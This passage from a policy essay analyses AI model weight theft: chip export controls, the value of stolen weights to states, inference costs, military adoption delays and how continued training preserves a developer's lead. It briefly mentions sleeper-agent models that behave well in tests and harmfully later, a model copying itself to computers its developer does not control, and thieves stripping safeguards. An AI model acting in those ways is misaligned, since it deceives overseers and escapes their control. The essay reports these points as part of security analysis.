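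### Chips as the fissile material of AI

If a thief can copy a model freely, a government that wants to limit who can build or use powerful AI has to control something other than the model. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".

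They base the parallel on several features of chips. Making advanced chips, like enriching uranium, takes an elaborate industrial process and a lot of money. The amount of compute largely determines how capable a model is, much as the quantity of fissile material affects the force of an explosion. They cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute that developers used and their models' scores on standard tests. And chips are physical objects, so a government can know where they are and stop smugglers from moving them. The three propose to license chip exports, track the chips and decommission old ones. (Their better-known proposal, to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects, is a separate idea.)

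Haydn Belfield suggests a similar treaty in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that the IAEA has not found compliant. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply this idea to the most advanced AI chips. The agreement could give each chip an identity number and record it in a registry, as a kind of material accounting.

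The parallel works because chips are rival goods. Stealing a chip deprives its owner of it, and a state with 10,000 chips cannot copy them to get 20,000. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) suggests that AI's physical infrastructure may even be easier to regulate than that of earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips.

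Other features of chips fit the comparison less well. States controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, but private companies design AI chips and sell them to other private companies in large numbers. Klyman and Piliero cite Nvidia's repeated success in getting around American export controls as evidence of strong commercial incentives. Ansari notes that chips also give off no radiation for border guards to detect. A customer abroad can also rent computing time over the internet without moving any chips, whereas a bomb maker needs physical possession of the plutonium.

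Chips have many uses, too. An inspector can measure whether a uranium sample is enriched to reactor or weapons level, but a chip used to train a medical model looks the same as one used to train a hacking tool. The *Chinchilla* paper observes that the two kinds of training need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

Plutonium stays useful far longer than AI chips do. Half of any stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, so a state that acquires enough for a hundred bombs can keep the ability to build them for as long as it likes. Frontier developers replace their chips every few years because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A state that depends on foreign chips therefore needs a constant supply, and cutting it off would start to set the state back within a few years. The same turnover puts large numbers of older chips on the market, which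 is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues want to decommission them.

Controls on chips also depend on there being only a few manufacturers. Ansari warns that this may not last, since China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Some of the proposed controls would be built into the chips, for instance to measure how much computing they do. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then there may be more manufacturers, some of them beyond the reach of the governments that wanted the controls.

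For the question of theft, the most serious flaw in the parallel is that training a model takes far more compute than running it. Every nuclear bomb needs its own full load of fissile material, whereas a developer needs the huge amount of compute for training only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that many more parties could operate an advanced system than could build one. Export controls that keep a state from training a frontier model may therefore leave it with enough chips to run a stolen one, at least on a modest scale. According to Hatz, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges a similar problem with its own proposals, which rely on controlling compute. The release of trained weights could undermine such controls and has no direct nuclear parallel.

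Chip controls and weight security depend on each other. A state that cannot buy enough chips to train a model has more reason to steal one, and the theft gives it a way around the controls.

### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Some critics think the comparison does more harm than good. Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs but consider the differences more important. AI development is spread across many companies and countries, and AI has no equivalent of the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons. They think governments have little hope of stopping the spread of a finished model and should focus on agreeing how to use AI responsibly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) draws a similar contrast between fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, and models, which spread cheaply once somebody releases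 the weights.

Zaidi and Dafoe, who themselves use nuclear history as a guide, note that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state has a secure second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. A latecomer that reaches this point can deter a rival with many more warheads, so the rival's lead loses much of its value. They see no obvious plateau of this kind in AI. If there is none, a thief with last year's model may remain at a serious disadvantage against a developer with a better one.

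Hatz replies to such criticism that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases don't match closely. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself, and nuclear strategy offers precise terms for describing how the cases differ. This seems right for theft. Someone who equated model weights with bomb designs would expect a thief to need years of further work, and someone who equated them with plutonium would expect the owner to notice the loss.

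The table compares the four things a thief might take.

| | Cost of another copy | Loss to the owner | How the owner might notice | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | High: a plant has to produce every kilogram | The material itself, and with it a number of bombs | Stocktaking reveals a shortage; radiation can expose smugglers | A working design, engineers and a means of delivery |
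| Bomb design | Almost nothing | Secrecy only | Nothing is missing; the spies may be caught | Fissile material and the industry to make it |
| Model weights | Very low: storage and data transfer | Exclusive use only | Nothing is missing; a large transfer may stand out | The architecture, chips, electricity and skilled operators |
| AI chips | High: a factory has to make every chip | The chips and the work they would have done | Counting reveals a shortage; no radiation gives smugglers away | Electricity, a data centre, and either a finished model or the means to train one |

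## What a thief can do with stolen weights

The second premise, that a copy is as good as the original, holds only for some thieves. How much a thief gets out of a stolen model depends on their chips, their staff and what they want it for.

The earlier formula for the stake in a race can allow for this. Suppose that a theft moves the two rivals only part of the way towards the outcome in which both have full use of the model, and call that part *u*. It is 0 if the thief cannot run the model at all, and 1 if the copy serves the thief as well as the original serves its owner. The stake is then

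(1 − *pu*) × (*W* − *L*).

In the invented example, a 50% chance of theft cut the stake from 100 to 50. If the thief can get only a fifth of the full use out of the weights, the same chance cuts the stake only to 90.

### What comes with the file

The thief gets the model's architecture and everything the model could do when it was copied. Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?* adds that the thief can remove the model's safeguards and then use it, for example, to develop weapons or monitor a whole population.

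The weights reveal much less about how to train another model. Banerjee makes an exception for models trained on the developer's internal documents, since a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them. A reader of the post doubted that developers put such secrets into their training data. Banerjee also points out that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's research secrets too.

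The thief does not get the developer's staff, customers or data centres, or the software that runs the model efficiently. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has written software that assigns work among them. The company said in its stock market filing that this software took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A thief without comparable software could still run the model, but would probably pay more for the same output.

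### Who would want a stolen model

Banerjee admits that the list is hasty, but it suggests that money is a weaker motive than one might expect. A state such as Russia could not profit from selling access to a stolen OpenAI model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the thief took an unreleased model, OpenAI could release it too and undercut the thief, unless corporate bureaucracy delayed the release. The thief could instead sell the file to another government, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee assumes that only states trying to build AGI themselves would buy it.

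China is a harder case than Russia. The Cipher Brief suggests that Chinese companies could distill a stolen model into smaller ones that cost less to run, and offer similar abilities at much lower prices than the American developer. A developer can cut off a customer who sends suspiciously many questions, but a company with the weights can produce as much training material from the model as its chips allow. Distillation would also make the theft harder to prove. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase, which lets the developer recognize a stolen copy being sold. A smaller model distilled from that copy might not have learned the reaction.

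The value of a stolen model also depends on what the thief could get for free. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stealing a frontier model's weights adds little, because the thief could download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards just as easily. Banerjee and The Cipher Brief both consider unreleased models more valuable targets, partly because they could speed up the thief's own AI research.

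Activists who believe that all models should be open might steal weights to publish them, not to gain an advantage for themselves. Publication would probably do the developer more commercial harm than a secret theft, since every competitor could then use the model. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing that it had robbed an American company would damage its diplomatic relations. The list also includes a case with no human thief, in which a model copies itself to computers that its developer does not control.

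### Who pays for running it

A thief who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. Many models give better answers when they use more inference compute, for instance by working through a problem at length before replying. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if developers come to rely mainly on this method, stealing weights will become much less attractive, because the thief will have to pay for the computing behind every answer.

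If training costs *F* and running the model costs *R*, theft saves the following share of the total:

*F* / (*F* + *R*).

If training a model and running it each cost $1 billion, a thief who steals the weights avoids the training cost and saves half the total. Ord considers a future in which training compute levels off at about what GPT-5 needed, while the compute used for each answer grows a hundredfold. Running the model for the same amount of work would then cost $100 billion, and theft would save only about 1 percent of the total.

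Ord makes an exception for a thief who needs only a few very good answers, such as information that would help in getting a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling could even help this thief, because more models could reach the necessary level if somebody spent enough on a single question. The table extends the example to thieves who use the model less than its developer does, with training costing $1 billion in every case.

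| Thief's use compared with the developer's | Share saved if the developer's running cost is $1 billion | Share saved if it is $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 1% |
| One hundredth | 99% | 50% |
| One ten-thousandth | 99.99% | 99% |

Inference costs therefore protect a developer quite well against a rival that wants to serve the same market, but hardly at all against a spy agency that needs answers to only a few questions. The calculation also assumes that the thief could have trained the model for the same price. A state that lacks the chips or the knowledge to train the model gets something it could not have bought, however much it spends on running the model.

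*Scaling inference*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, largely agrees with Ord that models that are expensive to run are hard for poor thieves to use, but warns that these models may be easier to steal. A small model that thinks for longer can match a larger one, and a smaller file takes less time to copy out under a limit on outgoing data. The four-terabyte model in the earlier example took 400 days to copy, and a one-terabyte model would take 100.

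Gwern, a reader, objected in the comments that developers can put the results of computationally intensive reasoning back into the weights. Once a model has solved a hard problem at great length, the developer can remove the dead ends and train another model on the solution, which may then solve similar problems with less computation. Ord also discusses this possibility, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. During training, which started from scratch, the program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search would choose. The finished program had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, which is still at the level of a professional player.

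If language models can learn in the same way, developers will spend the extra compute on training, and the thief will benefit without paying for it. Ord thinks it is not at all clear that they can, because the improvement may soon run out or need ever larger models. His argument about theft is therefore conditional, and he concludes only that heavy use of inference compute would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights.

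### What developers spend, and what a thief could afford

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the costs. Forlini reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, more than on anything else, and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. It had also committed to spend $542 billion to $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

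These figures combine training with running, so they can't be used to calculate the ratio on which Ord's argument depends. But a hundred-to-one ratio of running to training looks unlikely for now, because it would have left Anthropic only about $55 million for training in that quarter, too little for a company that releases several large models a year. *Scaling inference* cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which expected the leading developers to spend similar amounts on training and on running their models. On that estimate, a thief who wanted to operate at the developer's scale would save about half of the combined cost. OpenAI's plans for an exceptionally large reinforcement learning run, which it paused in 2026, also suggest that developers are still increasing their spending on training.

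Half is a large saving, but the remaining cost is enormous. Anthropic has its own weights, yet it tells investors that a shortage of compute could seriously harm its business. A rival that stole them would face the same shortage, probably without the same access to suppliers.

A thief with fewer chips than the developer can still run the model, but in fewer copies. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it at once. A thief with a hundredth of those chips could run ten thousand copies for every million of the developer's. If each copy needed a hundred times as much compute, the thief could run only a hundred. A hundred expert-level copies would be useful to an intelligence service but would not transform a national economy.

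Export controls make it harder for China to get the chips to run a stolen model, but DeepSeek already trains and runs large models there. The Cipher Brief describes distillation as a way for Chinese companies to get around the controls, since a smaller model needs fewer chips. Ord adds that the computers running a model don't have to be in the same place, whereas those used for training usually are. A state could spread the work over many ordinary data centres, including ones that had bought or rented their chips for other purposes, so he expects export controls and the monitoring of data centres to become less effective as inference becomes more important.

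A shortage of chips still matters in a long competition, even after a state steals its rival's model. *Scaling inference* suggests that if two states have the same expensive model, the one with more chips and electricity can outcompete the other.

### Why stolen designs did not give China an equal fighter

A thief also needs absorptive capacity, meaning the ability to put stolen technology to use. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that few states have the capacity to copy the best ones, even with the designs. They compare two rising powers that tried to copy such weapons.

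In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still caught up within three to five years, because it could use its civilian industry to build warships. The Krupp steelworks produced better armour than the British had, and German chemical companies supplied better propellants for the guns. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shots and 2.3 percent of German shots hit their targets.

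China had far more help in copying the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for stealth aircraft. China also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western companies and bought foreign engines to study.

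China's own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work on it began. Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that it was still inferior to the F-22. Parts of its shape made it easier to detect, and it had to use weaker engines than its designers intended. China spent about $22 billion developing combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015, but one of the new engines exploded in a ground test and the engineers reportedly could not find the cause. Copying did not save much money either. Each J-20 cost an estimated $100 million to $120 million, compared with about $143 million for an F-22.

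Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to how much knowledge a modern weapon requires and how hard that knowledge is to write down. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. People often learn to avoid such mistakes through years of trial and error, and each person knows only a small part of the whole. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that having foreign designs is much better than having none, but that they may be out of date, incomplete or hard to understand.

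Even the original maker can lose this kind of knowledge. When the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it could no longer make Fogbank, a material it had produced in the 1980s. Few records remained and most of the experts had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

Comparing the Dreadnought with stealth may exaggerate how much harder imitation has become over time. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth came from new research. It calls precision-guided weapons a better modern equivalent of the battleship because they also combine existing parts. China seems to have copied those weapons more successfully than stealth. On this view, imitation has always been easier for some kinds of technology than for others.

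### Whether the same obstacles protect software

Most of the obstacles that delayed the J-20 do not apply to model weights. China still had to build the jet, just as the Soviet Union had to build the bomb from its stolen design, but a thief with stolen weights already has the finished model. Computers copy files without the small errors that ruin a jet engine, and a thief can run the model without understanding why the developer chose a particular training method. The problem with Fogbank does not arise either, because a file still works after everyone who made it has left the company.

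A thief needs people who can run a large model, but such people are fairly common, since many organisations run open-weight models that somebody else trained. An unfamiliar model from a closed developer would take more work, and running it cheaply for millions of users would take much more. But a state that can break into a leading AI company can probably find engineers to get its model running.

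Gilli and Gilli's argument, like the history of atomic espionage, applies better to stolen research secrets than to stolen weights. In one of their examples, from the later Cold War, Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but making them required computer-controlled milling machines more precise than any the Soviet Union could build. A state that stole a training method but lacked enough advanced chips would be in much the same position.

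Gilli and Gilli also expect states to find it hard to build AI into weapons. Doing so would take heavy investment in many fields and a long period of trial and error, and they think it will get harder as weapons become more autonomous. A state that had stolen a perfect copy of the model would still face this difficulty.

### Military uses that take years

Stolen weights don't come with the systems, training and rules an army needs to use them. Suppose a state wants its army to use a stolen model to find targets in drone video. It has to connect the model to cameras and communications equipment from many suppliers, and run it on secure networks cut off from the internet, or perhaps on small computers in the field. Officers have to learn when to trust the model's output, and commanders have to decide who may act on it. The army may also have to change its doctrine, the principles by which it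 fights.

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) use the history of electricity to estimate how long such changes take. They regard both electricity and AI as general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy, keep improving for decades and need changes in many other technologies to reach their full effect. Armed forces took decades to adopt electricity's main military uses, which were searchlights, telephones, radio and the control of guns, not the death rays people expected in the late nineteenth century. The US Navy could have introduced radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers feared losing their authority on board.

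Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces benefit most if they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Before the First World War, the Russian military promoted electrification by training scientists, subsidising companies and collecting information about the latest technology, but it had few civilian electricians or factories to rely on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans listened to the Russians' poorly protected radio messages, learned where they were marching and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a smaller group of specialists, so Ding and Dafoe doubt that general backwardness explains its failure with electricity.

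They would not count buying a single generator as successful electrification, and by the same reasoning, stealing a single model would not give a state an AI-enabled army. If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, they think its full military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear.

That date rests on one precedent, and AI may spread faster. A model that writes software can do some of the work of integrating itself, which no generator could. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) raises the possibility that companies will drive the development of AI, so that military uses spread quickly and the first state to have them gains little advantage. Ding and Dafoe reply that rapid progress in a technology does not mean that armies adopt it rapidly.

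China also has a large AI industry, so it resembles Britain more than Russia in the history of electricity. The need for integration would hold China back much less than a thief without such an industry.

The same delays affect the owner of the model. If both armies need ten years to make good use of it, and the thief gets a copy in the first year, the owner loses most of its head start before gaining any military benefit. But if the owner has already spent eight years connecting its systems and training its officers, the thief still has to do most of that work itself. Because spies cannot copy this integration and training, a state that expects theft has a reason to invest in them.

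A cautious general might also hesitate to connect a stolen model to weapons. The Cipher Brief describes experiments in which researchers created "sleeper agent" models that behaved well in tests and harmfully later. It presents this as a way for China to sabotage American systems, but an American developer could hide a similar trap in its own weights in case they were stolen. A thief could not expose the trap by comparing two copies of the model, as Soviet scientists could compare bomb designs from different spies, because both copies would contain it.

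### Military uses that need little preparation

Cyber operations avoid most of these problems. An intelligence service already has hackers, targets and a chain of command, and the model's output is text or code that its staff can use at once. The Cipher Brief describes a test in which an AI model took more than 246 steps to break into a simulation of the network of Equifax, the American credit agency whose data hackers stole in 2017. The Cipher Brief also predicts that stolen models will help Chinese hackers find unknown software flaws and write programs that escape detection.

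Hacking is also where a thief can best make up for a shortage of chips. According to Ord, extra inference compute helps most with long tasks and with tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as programming. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, so a hacker can let the model try many approaches and keep the one that succeeds. Ord notes that a user can apply a thousand times more compute to a hard problem than to an easy one. A state with too few chips to do this for millions of customers might still willingly do it to find one way into a foreign power grid.

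The thief might even use the model before the developer's own government does, if that government has to negotiate with the company or wait for a release. A state that wants a lead in AI mainly for cyber operations could therefore lose most of that advantage to a thief with relatively few chips, at least until the state has a better model.

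## How continued training keeps a developer ahead

A stolen copy of a model's weights stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief improves it. The developer still has its staff, data and chips, and is usually already training the next model. This is the main objection to the third premise, that the copy stays valuable long enough to cancel the developer's lead.

In *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, Mathers argues that theft makes winning less valuable. This makes sense if little that happens after AGI matters. But if models keep improving, the thief only gets a model that the leader will soon surpass. To stay close, the thief has to keep stealing or learn to improve the stolen model.

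### A simple model of the gap

Suppose that the developer's capability grows by *g* points a year, that thefts come *T* years apart, and that the thief needs *d* years to put each copy to use. Assume for now that the thief adds nothing. When the thief starts using a copy, the developer is already *gd* points ahead. The gap then widens until the next copy is ready, *T* years later, when it reaches

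*g* × (*T* + *d*).

*g* can be estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests of AI models into one scale. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

If a thief steals a model once a year and needs three months to put it to use, the thief is between three and fifteen months behind the developer, and nine months behind on average. The gap in scores ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 ten months later.

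Real thefts do not happen at regular intervals. Irregular thefts leave a thief further behind on average than the same number of evenly spaced ones, because the thief spends more time in the long waits than in the short ones. If the waits alternate between six and eighteen months, the average gap rises from 10.5 points to about 12.3.

The table shows how the gap changes under other assumptions.

| Thefts | Time to put a copy to use | Thief's own improvements per year | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
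|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 months | None | 3.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Monthly | 3 months | None | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Yearly | 1 month | None | 1.2 points | 15.2 points |
| Yearly | 3 months | 7 points | 3.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Yearly | 3 months | 14 points | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |

A spy with lasting access to the developer's network might manage the monthly thefts in the second row. The thief would then trail the developer by about the time it takes to get a copy working, so anything that lengthens that time protects the lead. Limiting outgoing data is one way to do this. In the earlier example, a thief needed 400 days to copy a four-terabyte model unnoticed. If it took another three months to put the model to use, the thief would start out almost 19 points behind the developer's current model.

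How far ahead continued training keeps a developer also depends on how fast AI improves. Epoch AI found that scores rose by only 6 points a year among models without the reasoning technique. At that pace, a thief who steals a model every year would be between 1.5 and 7.5 points behind. If AI stopped improving, a single theft would close the gap permanently.

### Thieves who can improve the copy

A thief with a research programme can do better than wait for the next theft. If the thief improves the copy by *h* points a year, the largest gap falls to

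*gd* + (*g* − *h*) × *T*.

A thief who improves models as fast as the developer needs only one theft to stay three months behind indefinitely. One who improves them faster will eventually overtake the developer. A thief improving at 21 points a year would catch up six months after getting the copy working. But anyone who can match the pace of the frontier probably already has a large research programme, and would have been close behind without stealing anything.

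Stolen training methods raise *h*. They can be worth more than stolen weights, because the thief can use them to train models that the developer never made. But they go out of date as the developer finds better ones, and the thief's supply of chips limits how useful they are.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why better methods do not by themselves let a smaller developer catch up. When training gets cheaper, more people can afford a model of a given quality, which they call the access effect. Training a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a well-known test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a developer that spends as much as before also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. If two developers know the same methods, the one with more compute still has the better model.

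The advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves them much. Pilz and colleagues also point out that in practice the largest investors have increased their spending on compute much faster than everyone else, and have made discoveries that they keep to themselves. A thief who takes those discoveries removes the investors' advantage in knowledge but not their advantage in compute.

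### How far behind the followers are

Unlike the thief in the simple model, the states most able to steal an AI model have other sources of good ones. China has its own developers, and anyone can download an open-weight model, so the value of a theft depends on how far behind the thief would be without it.

Every model at the top of the Epoch index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026.

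Gaining 8 points at 14 points a year would take nearly seven months. The delay is shorter because Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher outright, the delay grows to six months.

Even that estimate of the lag may be too short. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers put more effort into improving the public scores. An evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), fits this pattern. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which were chosen before it saw any results and included some that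 are not public, the model was about eight months behind. It scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but 44 percent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that a later Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building websites, and that it cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's former flagship. The model did less well on broader measures. It scored 157.3 on the Epoch index, a level the frontier trend had passed in February, about five months earlier.

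In hacking, where a lead has military value, the gap was larger than the headline suggested. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and only a few closed models had finished it before.

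The trend is less clear. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models released by June 2026 trailed the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result, from October, that puts a newer model six to seven months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. All three sources put the gap at a matter of months, but they use different tests and definitions of catching up, so they cannot show whether it has really narrowed and then widened again.

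### What a theft is worth to a close follower

If Chinese developers are seven months behind, they will match today's best American model in about seven months even if nobody steals it. If Chinese spies steal the model today and engineers need three months to put it to use, the copy will be better than China's own models for only four months. If China is only four months behind, the copy will be better for one month.

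A theft is worth more to a state that is further behind, but open-weight models limit the gain for such states too. Without stealing anything, a government with no AI developers can download a model that matches the frontier of four to eight months ago. On these figures, each theft of weights alone gains the thief a few months' progress.

This estimate has two weaknesses. The thief's engineers may work faster because of what they learn from the copy, and the stolen model may be much better than anything on the market.

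A developer also loses less to theft when new models quickly overtake old ones. GPT-4 topped the Epoch index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). From September 2024 to June 2026, thirteen models set a new record, one every seven or eight weeks on average. Some of these records came from the company that held the previous one, but several came from competitors. A thief can only take away the exclusive use that a company would otherwise have had, and a company that expects a competitor to overtake its best model within months cannot be counting on years of exclusive use.

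### Models that the public cannot use

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test. A thief inside a developer's network could take one that nobody outside has seen. Epoch AI notes that its figures may understate the gap because the leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. There appears to be no public measurement of how far ahead the internal models are.

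Claude Mythos Preview gives some idea of how valuable such a model can be. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software flaws without human help, selected partners were already using it to find and repair flaws in their own products. Anyone who stole the weights then could have looked for the same flaws to exploit them.

If a developer delays releasing a model, a thief can be behind the developer but ahead of its customers. Suppose a developer finishes a model, uses it internally for six months and then sells it. A spy who copies the model on the first day and needs three months to get it working will have it running three months after the developer but three months before any customer. Those customers may include the developer's own government, so continued training can keep the company ahead of the thief without keeping its country's armed forces ahead.

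### When the stolen model can do research

If a stolen model can do AI research, the thief gets more than a snapshot of the developer's progress. The theft also raises the thief's own rate of progress, which we have so far treated as fixed. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes AI research five times as fast. A state that was behind could steal it and speed up its own developers by the same factor.

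There is some evidence that AI systems can already do part of this work. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) reports on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model. This is very close to what a thief would want to do with stolen weights. Locus, a system from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7 percent, more than any of the leading companies' agents in the comparison. It also beat the human baseline, but only with a huge amount of compute.

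That result weakens the assumption that a thief does not improve the copy, because a thief could use AI to make up for a lack of skilled researchers, though not for a lack of chips. PostTrainBench also covers only post-training, the later stage of development, so a high score does not mean that a system can invent new methods or manage a frontier model's training from the beginning. Anthropic estimates that this could change as soon as early 2027.

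The developer has the same model as the thief, had it first and probably has more chips to run it on. Both sides speed up, and the effect on the developer's lead depends on the numbers. Participants in an online debate about racing have worked through a case.

One of them describes a hypothetical developer with an AI agent that automates about 90 percent of AI research. At full speed, the developer needs four months to train a much better agent, and that agent needs another four to produce a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. A rival gets hold of the first agent but has only a fifth of the compute, so each step takes it twenty months. Without the weights, the rival would need about eighteen months to build a similar agent before it could start.

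On these estimates, the developer finishes after 8 months. The rival finishes after 40 months with the stolen agent and after 58 without it. The theft cuts the developer's lead from 50 months to 32, but the developer still finishes well ahead.

But neither side knows the real numbers. The developer thinks each of its own steps might take 2 to 8 months, and each of the rival's 5 to 80. In the worst case, the developer needs 16 months and the rival needs 10. Without the theft, the rival would also have had to spend at least a year building the first agent, for a total of at least 22 months, so the developer would have finished first even in the worst case.

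The participant who devised the scenario therefore thinks the theft does harm by making the developer afraid of losing. A developer sure of its lead could spend more than half of its compute on safety and still have time to negotiate with the rival. With half its compute, it would need about 16 months instead of 8, still less than the rival's 22. A developer that might be losing cannot spare the compute or the time. In this scenario the theft makes both sides hurry, the opposite of what the argument about incentives predicts.

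A second participant objects, with a lot of uncertainty, that compute will probably matter more than who has which weights. If so, theft changes less than the scenario suggests. A third expects a different order of events. A company builds a model that speeds up research tenfold, for commercial reasons and without much worry about theft, and China steals it immediately. The US government secures the company only after the theft, and the race towards much more capable systems continues because China's research has sped up too. If the security had come first, the United States would have had a larger lead and could have waited longer before taking the most dangerous steps.

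The rival in the first scenario is also further behind than China now appears to be. Its lag of eighteen months is more than twice the average gap between American and Chinese models. If the rival were seven months behind and needed three months to put the stolen agent to use, the theft would save it four months. Four months is a small part of a lead of years, but it is half the time the developer needs to build a superintelligence.

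### The theft of Agent-2

The best-known story about such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast. In it, the American company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and concentrates on AI systems that speed up AI research. China, whose leading company is DeepCent, steals the weights of one of these systems, Agent-2.

In *AI 2027*, the theft intensifies the rivalry, and nobody concludes that competing is no longer worthwhile. OpenBrain still has more compute and keeps training. By the middle of 2027, its newer systems have made its research ten times as fast, and they go on to produce Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The system DeepCent stole is very useful, but by then OpenBrain no longer relies on it.

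This is fiction and proves nothing about real developers, but it shows how a stolen research system can speed up the thief a great deal and still leave the thief behind the developer.

A forum post that builds on the story, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the…*, offers a formula for this. Let *k* be the capability of a side's AI systems, *C* its compute, and *f*(*k*) the amount by which AI systems of that capability speed up research. The rate of progress is then

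√*C* × *f*(*k*).

Both sides have the same *k* immediately after a theft, so the side with more compute improves faster. It then has better research systems, which speed it up further. The thief can overtake the leader only if it gets more compute, or if the leader slows down or loses compute. The post applies the formula to a scenario in which China invades Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, to find the month, if any, in which DeepCent passes OpenBrain.

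With speed proportional to the square root of compute, a shortage of chips slows a rival less than it did in the online debate. A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute progresses at about 45 percent of the leader's speed instead of 20 percent. Each step in the debated scenario would then take the rival about nine months instead of twenty, and it would finish ten months after the developer instead of 32. Without the theft, the developer's lead would have been 28 months, so the theft now removes almost two thirds of it.

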